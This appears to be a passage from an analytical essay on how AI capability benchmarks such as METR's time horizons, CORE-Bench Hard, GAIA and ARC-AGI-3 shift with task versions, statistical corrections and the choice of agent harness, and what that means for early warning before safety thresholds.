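The new tasks probably account for most of the change in results. METR ran the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on them under the old platform, Vivaria, before OpenAI withdrew the model, so the change of platform cannot explain that model's 35% fall. METR thinks the new tasks likely come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

The large falls in GPT-4's horizon may still reflect small differences in performance. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI systems as tasks that take 30. If a model's success rate drops by only five percentage points between 3-minute and 9-minute tasks, a new set of tasks that lowers its success rate by five points throughout that range would cut a 9-minute horizon to 3 minutes. When Nguyen and Fithian allowed for how little difficulty changes over this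 range, some horizons for models of that era moved outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. The lower end of the trend since 2023 therefore depends on the models whose horizons are hardest to estimate.

METR notes that the new doubling time lies within the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. This is weak evidence that the two versions agree. As METR acknowledges, the interval shows how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas version 1.1 kept most of the old ones. Two estimates that share so many tasks should be closer together than two estimates from separate sets. A week before the release, one of the original study's main authors wrote in a note for METR (2026) that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

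The choice of version affects how much warning the trend gives. Suppose a developer must have stronger precautions in place before time horizons reach eight times today's level, which is three doublings away. It has 16 months if horizons double every 165 days, 13 months if they double every 131 days, and less than nine months if they follow version 1.1's trend since 2024.

### Why the long trend hardly changed

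METR also compared doubling times over the whole period since 2019, which were 195.8 days on the old version and 196.5 on the new one. This agreement is weaker evidence for the long trend than it appears, because METR had not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new version. It joined their old estimates to the new estimates for later models, so both trend lines start from the same three points.

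Those points largely determine the slope because they are so far from the others. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the original study, puts GPT-2's horizon at 2 seconds. The horizon doubles 13.1 times between there and the old estimate of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Raising that estimate to 320 minutes adds only 0.15 of a doubling, or about 1%. The two GPT-4 models, whose estimates fell furthest, lie between the ends of the line, so lowering their estimates affects the trend's curvature more than its overall slope. METR noticed that the joined trend fitted a straight line slightly less well.

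The near-identical doubling times therefore do not show that the versions would measure the same early progress, because METR did not rerun the early models. A rerun would have made the long trend steeper if those models' horizons had fallen by half, as GPT-4's did on average, and flatter if they had risen.

The early part of the trend already relied on substitute models. By the time of METR's original study, OpenAI had withdrawn the versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 that METR wanted to measure, so Kwa and colleagues tested models that OpenAI advertised as equivalent and plotted the results at the originals' release dates. Nobody outside OpenAI can now check how close the substitutes were.

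METR avoided this problem with two later models, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and OpenAI's o1-preview, by running them on the new tasks while they were still available, though only on Vivaria.

### What a planned linking study would have done

METR attributes the change in trend partly to having updated its tasks without rigid selection criteria. A planned study would first have decided how many tasks of each length and subject to include and what standard they must meet. Including a few more or fewer machine learning research tasks could move the latest point on the chart by hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours on the full suite. When METR left out the 34 publicly available tasks, the model's horizon fell by 40% to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by 5–10%. Nearly all of the difference came from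 RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks that supplies five of the suite's 228. Anthropic said that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is simply good at this kind of work.

Fixed criteria would also guard against bias in which tasks get repaired. Evaluators often find a faulty task by investigating why a capable model failed it. If they repair mainly the tasks that strong models fail, the repairs will raise those models' scores more than the scores of weak models, which would fail even the repaired tasks. Checking every task in the same way, whatever the models' results, would avoid this.

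A planned study would also have kept a core of unaltered tasks as anchors and reported results on the core alone. METR left 102 of the original 170 tasks unaltered. But both versions include 66 tasks that take people 30 seconds or less, and these are almost useless for measuring a model with a horizon of several hours. If METR altered none of these short tasks, only 36 of the unaltered tasks are longer. NAEP had at least 53 common questions when it linked its reading results for 17-year-olds in the 1980s, and all of them suited the pupils who took the test.

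METR could have enlarged the core by estimating difficulty from the models' results instead of from human times. For 13 of the altered tasks, METR had changed only its estimate of how long people take, so models faced the same problem as before. Nguyen and Fithian estimated abilities in roughly this way, using human times only as a guide to difficulty. After rescaling, the abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. An evaluator could link the two versions on this ability scale, then convert the result to hours.

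Finally, in a planned study, evaluators would have reserved some models for the comparison. METR has complete results for only three models, none of them among the weakest or strongest in the series. A better set would cover the whole range of ability, and evaluators would run it under all four combinations of tasks and software before any developer withdrew a model. Open-weight models are especially useful because anyone can download and keep their files, so nobody can withdraw them. METR had already measured several by January 2026, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They were weaker than the best commercial models of their time, so they could anchor the lower and middle parts of the scale but not the top.

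All this takes time that METR could otherwise spend on new models. METR runs about 1,000 attempts to evaluate one model, which typically takes at least one to two weeks. It also had good reason to hurry, because the old version had too few long tasks for the strongest models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, describes even the expanded suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could already do most of it. A link between versions is more useful when versions change this often, because each unplanned change adds uncertainty to the trend.

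### The March 2026 correction

On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical analysis. The tasks, the software and the models' results stayed the same, but the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. The correction affected earlier models less.

When METR's code fitted each model's horizon h and slope β, it applied a penalty that grew with β². Such penalties, called regularisation, are commonly used to stop estimates from becoming extreme, but this one was strong enough to make every curve slightly too flat.

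A flatter curve matters most when a model's 50% point is close to the end of the available tasks. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks and there are few longer ones. The slope then largely determines where the curve reaches 50%, which is at 15.8 hours with β = 0.7 per doubling of task length and 19.8 hours with β = 0.6. The effect is reversed for a weak model. If it succeeds on 20% of four-minute tasks and there are few shorter ones, the flatter curve lowers its horizon from about 1.0 minutes to 0.8. The mistake therefore tended to exaggerate growth.

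Kwa and colleagues had checked this choice in 2025 and found that regularisation made little difference to the trend. The best model they had tested, o3, had a horizon of under two hours, well inside the range of the tasks. The same setting became a problem as models approached the end of that range, so an unchanged analysis can produce larger errors as models improve.

METR published its comparison of the two versions about five weeks before the correction, so the mistake affects both columns of horizons. It therefore probably explains little of the difference between them.

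The mistake was easier to correct than a change of tasks or software would have been. METR had kept every run's result, so it could recalculate the horizons of withdrawn models without access to them. METR also publishes its data and code and displays both versions of the series on one page. Every model on the chart has to be analyzed the same way. When evaluators improve the analysis, they can apply it to all past results and publish the old and new trends together.

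Several reasonable analyses would give different time horizons for the strongest models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and does not take the central estimate of 12 hours literally. When METR recalculated this horizon as if the model had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, it fell from 12 hours to 9. The real model sometimes fails easy tasks, and those failures flatten the fitted curve, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Giving all models the same slope reduces this problem. Across all the methods METR tried, the model's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5.

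Horizon estimates can rise or fall depending on how human times are handled. METR roughly estimates that correcting for noise in the task lengths would lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. Neither adjustment necessarily changes the doubling time much, but ErnestScribbler identified a bias that could. If the people who attempted the harder tasks were more skilled, their times make those tasks look too short, and the true trend is steeper than METR's chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this.

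## METR's test of commercial coding harnesses

In 2025, programmers who used AI often did so through products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Both are harnesses that their developers keep improving, and many programmers credit them with much of that year's practical progress. If they are right, tests run with a plain research harness miss part of that progress.

The objection is that the gap between measured and attainable horizons grew during 2025, violating the constant-gap condition. If commercial harnesses gave models no advantage at the start of the year but doubled their horizons by the end, METR's warning would come one doubling time late, which is 131 days at the growth rate since 2023 in version 1.1. In February 2026, METR tested the objection by running two models in commercial harnesses and comparing the results with those from its own harnesses.

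### How the four harnesses work

METR makes most of its measurements with two harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a plain loop of actions and results. Triframe adds several calls to the model before each action:

1. One call, the advisor, works out a strategy.
2. Several parallel calls, the actors, each propose an action.
3. Several more parallel calls, the raters, compare the proposals.
4. The harness carries out only the proposal with the highest rating.

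Codex is similar to ReAct but has a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code also has a simple main loop, but the model can start subagents, which are separate calls to the model with their own assignments, to search through code or plan the next steps. Both products give the model much more elaborate instructions than METR's harnesses do, including an instruction to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

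There was good reason to expect the commercial products to outperform METR's harnesses, because Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised their products for their own models, while METR has not tuned either of its harnesses for one developer's models. METR originally developed its Triframe harness for OpenAI's o1-preview, but considers it suited to reasoning models in general, which work through a problem in writing before they act.

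### The February 2026 experiment

METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. It then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens in each harness, and GPT-5 had 16 million. METR connected Claude Code and Codex to its test platform with existing adapters, which it modified to show the model how much of its budget it had used and to retry requests that timed out.

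METR then looked for tasks on which a commercial harness had done much worse than its own, and checked the records of those runs for technical faults. The scoring program had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored them. These corrections could only help the commercial harnesses.

Neither product did significantly better or worse than the METR harness it was compared with. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. A computer makes each bootstrap sample by drawing task families, tasks and runs at random from the real ones, with repeats allowed, and then recalculates the horizons. Repeating this many times shows how often the result would change with somewhat different tasks or different luck in the runs.

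The samples split almost evenly for Opus 4.5. For GPT-5, METR's harness, Triframe, did better in 85.5% of them, which is some evidence in its favor but well short of the 97.5% that a two-sided test at the usual 5% level requires.

The percentages give the direction of a difference but not its size, because a win by one minute counts as much as a win by three hours. An even split can therefore hide a sizeable advantage. Suppose that the ratio of the two horizons, measured in doublings, follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a doubling. The results would then mean:

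| Comparison | Share of samples won | Estimated difference in horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code against ReAct | 50.7% | about 1% higher | 49% lower to 98% higher |
| Codex against Triframe | 14.5% | 31% lower | 65% lower to 37% higher |

If the standard deviation were only a fifth of a doubling, the interval for Claude Code would run from 24% lower to 32% higher. METR rightly concludes only that the products do not make a huge difference to these two models' horizons. A test of this kind could easily miss even a 30% advantage, which would give about seven weeks of warning if horizons double every 131 days.

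METR also checked whether the commercial harnesses needed more tokens than its own. It plotted the time horizon of each combination of model and harness against the number of tokens used, counting unfinished runs as failures. If the curve levels off well before the budget runs out, more tokens would probably not help. The curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off, so METR reran that combination with 32 million tokens, four times the original budget. In preliminary results, the horizon barely changed. METR did not rerun GPT-5 in Codex with a larger budget.

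### Harnesses built for use with a person present

Some of the failures suggest why the products did not do better. At the end of many runs in Codex, GPT-5 wrote a short report offering further help, although no user was there to reply. In one run in Claude Code, Opus 4.5 found at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In another task that limited queries to a function, it several times used most of its queries on a script that did not print the results. A programmer watching the run could have corrected either of the last two mistakes with a one-sentence message.

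METR describes its adapters as rough and thinks small changes, such as instructions not to give up early, could improve the results moderately. It also tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which may be better at using the Codex harness, though METR doubts that using GPT-5-Codex would more than double the horizon. METR's earlier estimates, from November 2025, support that doubt. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an estimated horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's harness and less than an hour in Codex. The task sets were not identical, but the estimates show that a model made for coding in Codex does not always do better there on METR's tasks.

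The programmers' experience and METR's results may both be right. Programmers check a product's work as it goes, whereas models do METR's tasks without human help. A product could therefore make a programmer much more productive without lengthening the tasks that a model can finish alone. This matters for thresholds such as Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, because researchers with better products could speed up progress while the measured time horizon stays the same.

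### Similar pass rates, different token use

Later studies also found that changing the harness often has little effect on how many coding tasks a model solves. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source harnesses. They ran each combination once on each of 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, which tests command-line work.

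| Harness | Qwen: tasks solved | MiniMax: tasks solved | Qwen: tokens per solved task | MiniMax: tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

For each model, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between harnesses, and only the 8-point gap was borderline statistically significant. Tokens per solved task, including those used in failed attempts, differed about fortyfold. The number of turns explains little of this difference, since Qwen averaged 18 turns in Goose and 22 in OpenCode.

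The fortyfold figure is probably too high. Goose's total for Qwen is about 13,500 tokens per task, or 750 per turn. A harness normally resends its instructions and the growing record of the run on every turn. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found that even the leanest of their three harnesses used 800 tokens per step on instructions and tool descriptions alone. Goose's totals may therefore leave out text that the others count. Vats and Golev consider the ratio robust, though they say that differences in token accounting could be a cause. They counted tokens in the same way for OpenHands-SDK and OpenCode, whose token use differs by a factor of only 1.4 with Qwen and 1.8 with MiniMax.

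Liu and Han themselves found smaller differences in cost. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line. Depending on the model, the most expensive harness cost from under 10% more than the cheapest to three or four times as much. A harness that uses more tokens for the same work exhausts a fixed budget sooner, so METR was right to rerun Claude Code with a larger budget.

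Liu and Han also repeated runs unchanged to see how much results vary by chance. On the 45 hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified, a repeat changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Changing the harness also changed the outcome of 13%, and changing the model changed 26%. Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model than the one METR tested, solved 36 or 37 of the 45 problems in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

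In one of their checks, Claude Opus 5's scores in a year-old release of Claude Code and in the current one differed by at most one problem out of 45. But 45 problems are too few to show how much Claude Code itself has improved. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison of this size would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time.

### A harness for each model

Some models work unusually well or badly with a particular harness, even when the harnesses differ little on average. Liu and Han found that with Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on the easier SWE-bench Verified problems. This is probably because OpenCode does not prompt the model to continue when a reply reaches the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hardest problems. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues also find that the same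 harness can help one model and hinder another. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, the choice of harness changed a single model's accuracy by as much as 28 points.

METR's preliminary measurements show a similar pattern, with Opus 4.5 seeming to do better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. METR therefore has good reason to choose a harness for each model, as it does, from a list that includes ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code and Codex. It bases the choice on a small development set. If it chose using the main test's tasks instead, it would tend to pick a harness that had done well on them partly by luck, which would inflate the published score.

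METR's series thus keeps the procedure stable while the harness varies. These invented horizons, in hours, show what that gains:

| | ReAct | Triframe | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Newer model | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Growth | 1.25× | 2.7× | 2× |

An evaluator who used only ReAct would report slow growth, while one who used only Triframe would report fast growth, because each harness happens to suit one of the models. Choosing the better harness for each model avoids this problem and better reflects what users can achieve, since they can choose too.

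The drawback is that growth no longer reflects the model alone. Suppose METR adds a third harness to its list before testing the newer model, and the newer model reaches 10 hours in that harness. The chart now shows growth of 2.5× over the older model's 4 hours. If the older model would have reached 5 hours in the new harness, growth within that harness is still 2×. A longer list can raise the best available score but never lower it, so adding harnesses tends to make the trend too steep unless METR also reruns older models in them. The February experiment ran this kind of check on two models and found no sign that adding Claude Code and Codex to the list would raise scores much.

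METR may also choose the wrong harness, because a small development set reveals only large differences between harnesses. In the invented example, choosing ReAct for the newer model would cut its measured horizon from 8 hours to 5 and the measured growth from 2× to 1.25×. Mistakes are most likely when two harnesses perform similarly, which is also when they affect the measurement least.

If METR ran every new model in both ReAct and Triframe, published both results and said which one it chose, readers could see how much of a rise came from the choice of harness. This would also roughly double the 1,000 or so runs that METR needs for each model.

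## Where the harness changed the trend

On METR's tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well in Claude Code as in a plain research harness. On CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark built from published scientific papers, the same model solved 42% of the tasks in a research harness and 78% in Claude Code. Older models gained less from Claude Code, so an evaluator who used only the research harness would have seen slower progress during 2025 than one who used Claude Code.

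### Two trends on CORE-Bench Hard

In each of the 45 tasks, the model gets the code and data behind a paper in computer science, medicine or the social sciences. It has to install the software the code needs, run the code, and answer questions about the results. A team at Princeton University runs the benchmark as part of its Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests many models in shared harnesses. Such comparisons used to be rare. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) chose nine benchmarks for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* and found only two on which anyone had tested four or more of their models in the same harness.

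The shared harness for CORE-Bench Hard is CORE-Agent, which works with any developer's models and gives them instructions for this kind of task. Late in 2025 the researcher Nicholas Carlini submitted a set-up that used Claude Code instead. The leaderboard's pages for *CORE-Agent* and *Claude Code* give these results for four Claude models:

| Model (2025 release) | Solved in CORE-Agent | Solved in Claude Code | Gain in tasks | Gain in log-odds |
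|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 (May) | 13 (28.9%) | 21 (46.7%) | 8 | 0.77 |
| Opus 4.1 (August) | 23 (51.1%) | 19 (42.2%) | −4 | −0.36 |
| Sonnet 4.5 (September) | 17 (37.8%) | 28 (62.2%) | 11 | 1.00 |
| Opus 4.5 (November) | 19 (42.2%) | 35 (77.8%) | 16 | 1.57 |

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of successes divided by failures. Opus 4.5 solved 19 tasks and failed 26 in CORE-Agent, so its log-odds were ln(19/26), or −0.31. In Claude Code it solved 35 and failed 10, so its log-odds were ln(35/10), or 1.25. Log-odds suit this comparison better than percentage points because they equal ability minus difficulty in the item response model with a = 1, whereas a rise of ten percentage points takes a larger gain in ability near 90% than near 50%.

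The CORE-Agent results rose by 0.59 in log-odds, from −0.90 for Sonnet 4, released in May, to −0.31 for Opus 4.5, released in November. The Claude Code results started at −0.13 and rose by 1.39. The gap between the two harnesses doubled over the six months, and the rise with CORE-Agent was only 42% of the rise with Claude Code.

Suppose a developer needed stronger precautions once a model could solve 75% of these tasks, which is 1.10 in log-odds. Opus 4.5 passed that level in Claude Code in November 2025. An evaluator who extended the CORE-Agent line would have forecast the crossing for early 2027, about 14 months too late. Knowing how much Claude Code had helped Sonnet 4 would not have been enough to correct the forecast. Adding Sonnet 4's gain of 0.77 in log-odds to Opus 4.5's CORE-Agent result gives an estimate of 61%, but Opus 4.5 scored 78% because it gained more from Claude Code than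 Sonnet 4 did.

The evidence that the gap grew is weaker than the table suggests. Sonnet 4's gain and Opus 4.5's differ by only eight tasks, and the leaderboard's page for *CORE-Bench Hard* lists a single run for each combination. If the four scores were independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the growth in the gap would run from −0.5 to 2.1 in log-odds, which includes zero. All four runs used the same tasks, so the true interval is probably narrower, but the totals alone do not show by how much.

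Sonnet and Opus models also differ in size and price, but Claude Code's gain over CORE-Agent still grew within each line, from 8 tasks to 11 for Sonnet and from −4 to 16 for Opus. In CORE-Agent, Opus seemed to get worse between August and November, falling from 23 tasks to 19, while in Claude Code it rose from 19 to 35. Some of that contrast is probably noise, because Opus 4.1 solved only 19 tasks in CORE-Agent when it had a larger reasoning budget. With the larger-budget scores as the baseline for all four models, Claude Code's gains are 6, 0, 8 and 16 tasks in order of release, so the gap still widened.

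The Princeton team's December 2025 account, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, offers two possible explanations. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may hinder stronger ones. The second would be a hazard for any fixed harness, because instructions written for one generation of models stay in place for the next. The team had assumed that models and harnesses were only loosely connected, so that one harness could be used across models, but it now doubted this. The home page of Princeton University's *HAL* leaderboard carries a notice that the team has paused adding new models.

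### The same comparison on corrected tasks

The grading program for CORE-Bench Hard rejected some correct answers because of tiny rounding differences, or because the model had read an ambiguous question in a different but valid way. The Princeton team checked Opus 4.5's answers in Claude Code by hand, accepted several more, and dropped a task whose data was no longer online. These changes raised the score from 78% to 95%. The leaderboard has a corrected score for this run only, so plotting 95% alongside the other results would be a mistake.

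Faults of this kind are hard to find early. When the team built the benchmark, the best score was about 20%, and few models got far enough into a task for the grading to matter. As models improve, they run into more of these faults and lose more points, which flattens the trend in any harness.

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, searched the records of the best runs and found errors in 15 tasks. In 20 tasks, four of which also had errors, a model could get the answer by a shortcut, such as reading it from a file that was already there. Their corrected version has 39 tasks, ten of them new. They ran three models in three harnesses each, with the reasoning setting in brackets where it matters:

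| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's own harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% (medium) | 84.6% (high) | 94.9% (medium), 97.4% (high) |

The widening gap does not reappear. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code leads CORE-Agent by three tasks instead of 16, and with the newer Opus 4.6, CORE-Agent leads by three. On these figures, the shared harness would overstate the improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

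But Nadgir and colleagues allowed five hours per task in CORE-Agent and only 45 minutes in the other harnesses. Five of Claude Code's seven failures were timeouts, and in one of them Opus 4.6 had already computed the right answer. With equal time, Claude Code might have kept its lead. Neither the widening in 2025 nor its disappearance is firmly established, and both depend on parts of the protocol that a leaderboard score does not show.

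GPT-5.4's result is harder to dismiss. The model solved 17 fewer tasks in CORE-Agent than in Codex at the same reasoning setting, even though it had far more time in CORE-Agent. Judging from the records, this may be because it read a chart by eye in 56% of CORE-Agent runs, compared with 1% of Codex runs, often after giving up on the paper's code. In one task, broken links had left the data folder empty, and GPT-5.4 searched the web and submitted a figure from the wrong experiment. Opus 4.6 repaired the links when it met a similar fault. Part of the difference between the two models' scores therefore came from how they handled a defect in the test set-up.

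The protocol can also change between versions of the same harness. GPT-5.1 scored about 40% higher in version 0.122 of Codex than in version 0.130.0, where it issued a third fewer commands and wrote a quarter as much. Liu and Han found almost no difference between two releases of Claude Code a year apart, so not every update matters. To use a product as a fixed harness, an evaluator has to keep a copy of one version.

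### Whether stronger models depend less on the harness

One might expect the problem to fade as models improve, because a capable model can make do with poor tools. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* tested this prediction, which its author had registered publicly before collecting any data. GAIA's questions call for web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The study used 53 questions from its easiest level and 86 from the next, with three attempts at each, in three harnesses:

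- A ReAct loop.
- A harness with three roles, in which a planner divides up the task, an actor carries out the parts and a rater checks progress.
- A harness in which the model first writes a plan without using tools, and then starts afresh with the plan and carries it out.

Five models took part, and 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs finished. For each model, the study subtracted the accuracy in its worst harness from the accuracy in its best. The differences, in percentage points, were:

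| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

The prediction that stronger models would depend less on the harness held on the easier questions, where the difference between harnesses shrank steadily from the weakest Claude model to the strongest. It failed on the harder questions, where Opus 4.7 had the largest difference of any model, scoring 84% in the three-role harness and 56% in ReAct. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the harness affected all models equally, but the effects did not vary in the predicted direction. GPT-5.5 depended little on the harness at either difficulty level, so a model's developer may matter more here than its strength.

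The split by difficulty helps to explain why earlier findings disagree. Epoch AI found that the harness matters most for weaker models. An evaluator would see this pattern on tasks that strong models can already do in any harness, because a better harness can add little there. Tasks that bear on a capability threshold are usually ones that models have only begun to solve, and on these an evaluator cannot count on the gap between harnesses closing by itself.

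The 28-point difference leaves out runs that failed because of a fault in the connection to Anthropic's service, which mostly affected the two planning harnesses. Counting those runs as wrong answers halves the difference to 14 points. ReAct had a web browser instead of the search tool used by the other two harnesses, and it had no text editor, so the comparison mixes the effects of the loop and the tools. The study also switched off extended reasoning for every model to save money, although users who want the best performance would switch it on.

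The study also doesn't measure a trend over time, because its three Claude models differ mainly in size. *The Harness Moves the Score* (Donahue, 2026) did look at release dates. Across 64 cases in which the same model had run in two harnesses, the median difference was 16 points, and it grew by 2.6 points for each year later the model was released. For some benchmarks, however, Donahue compared each model's highest-scoring harness with its lowest. That gap tends to widen as more harnesses are tried, and newer models have more entries, which alone could produce a rise of this size. Donahue's account of CORE-Bench Hard also leaves out Opus 4.1, the one model that did worse in Claude Code.

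### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

The largest recent differences come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games without stated rules or goals. The model sees a grid of coloured cells, chooses actions and has to work out what counts as winning. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people playing for the first time. A score of 100% means it finished every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

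ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI-3 test, ran OpenAI's models in two harnesses. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The other, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% in the standard harness at a cost of $26,000 and 99.9% with the adapter at a cost of $19,000. OpenAI announced that artificial general intelligence had arrived based on the higher score, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

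In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3 (TecStudio, *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas*, 2026). That run also used the adapter (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). In the standard harness, the model scored 70.3% (ARC Prize figure, quoted in Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026), while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026).

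No safety policy has a threshold on ARC-AGI-3, and skill at puzzle games is at most indirect evidence about cyberattacks or automated research. But suppose a policy did call for stronger precautions at 90%. An evaluator who had only the 70.3% score would place GPT-6.2 Astra well below the threshold. That would be wrong, because the model scored 100% using features that are also available to OpenAI's customers, and passing in one realistic set-up is enough to cross the threshold. The scale ends at 100%, so the score doesn't measure how far beyond the threshold the model is.

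The 79% supports the conclusion that Fable 5.2 plays these games better than GPT-6.2 Astra when both have the same minimal support. It does not show that Fable 5.2 is below 90%, and it is not comparable with the 100%, because the adapter was made for OpenAI's models. There is some reason to think Fable 5.2 would also pass in a better harness, because two older Claude models reached 99% on the public games in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

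The gap between the harnesses shrank from 37.2 points for the older OpenAI model to 29.7 for the newer one because the standard score rose by 7.6 points while the adapted score had almost no room to rise. The smaller gap is therefore not evidence that the newer model depends less on the adapter. Near the top of the scale, progress is visible only with the weaker harness, which is a practical reason to keep using it after a better one exists.

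The months before GPT-6 Astra are more instructive for early warning. In the standard harness, the best verified score on the non-public games rose from 0.51% in March 2026 to 7.78% in July, when ARC Prize tested GPT-5.6 Sol. Few people who saw that score would have expected 63% in early September. But in July, GPT-5.6 was scoring much higher in better harnesses. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that keeping the model's reasoning and turning on compaction had tripled GPT-5.6's scores. In Zeng and colleagues' harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games, compared with 13% in the standard one.

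That harness has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens on the screen, and use it to plan. ARC Prize observed GPT-6 Astra doing something similar in September, describing the games to itself as compact sets of logical rules. If models often learn to do unaided what a harness once made them do, then a model's performance in a strong harness indicates how the next generation will perform in a weak one. This is only one example, and the strong harness's scores were somewhat inflated, because the designers could refine it on the public games and they reran games with poor scores and kept the better result.

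The standard harness also changed during the series. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* shows that the organization rewrote the default prompt around the time Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%, to invite models more explicitly to carry information forward. The spending limit at the time was $10,000 per test, whereas GPT-6 Astra's standard run cost $26,000. The first and last points on the standard line therefore come from different protocols, though these changes probably explain little of the rise from 8% to 63%.

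### The case for a common harness

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* that models should be tested in a common harness, although these results might seem to support testing each model in whichever harness suits it best. If two models run in different harnesses, nobody can tell how much of the difference in their scores comes from the models.

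Small choices in a harness can determine whether a model passes a task. If a model writes a command with a stray comma, a strict harness counts a failed action, while a lenient one repairs the command and runs it. When the record of a run grows too long, one harness deletes the oldest part and another summarises it, and a model that needs an early detail will fail only in the first. Zhu and colleagues propose fixing such mechanisms for all models while letting each benchmark choose its own tasks and tools. They also propose numbering each version of the common harness and not comparing scores across versions.

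They also don't accept Claude Code or Codex as the common harness, because developers often train models to suit their own product. Running a competitor's model in Claude Code would partly measure how well it works with software designed for Claude.

Even a neutral party's harness can favour some models. Zhu and colleagues recommend smolagents as a reference harness, the software library on which the Princeton team built CORE-Agent. GPT-5.4 solved 51% of the corrected CORE-Bench tasks in CORE-Agent, against 95% in Codex. Zhu and colleagues compare a controlled test to a written examination and expect that a candidate who fails it is unlikely to succeed in practice. Yet GPT-5.4 did roughly this on CORE-Bench, scoring poorly in the controlled test but well in another harness, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the same on ARC-AGI-3. The comparison with a wind tunnel is also less exact than it seems, because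 a model may already have been trained in a particular harness, while a wing isn't trained at all.

This matters less if a harness affects all models alike. Gundlach and colleagues tested whether it does, using the Princeton leaderboard's data on 18 models and eight benchmarks. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of data analysis, models were consistently more accurate and cheaper to run with a specialised harness than with a general-purpose one. A fixed harness can measure growth well in a case like that, because it holds every model back in a similar way. On GAIA, the specialised harness helped some models and hurt others. Model rankings changed substantially between harnesses on most of the benchmarks, though they stayed much the same on SciCode, a test of scientific programming.

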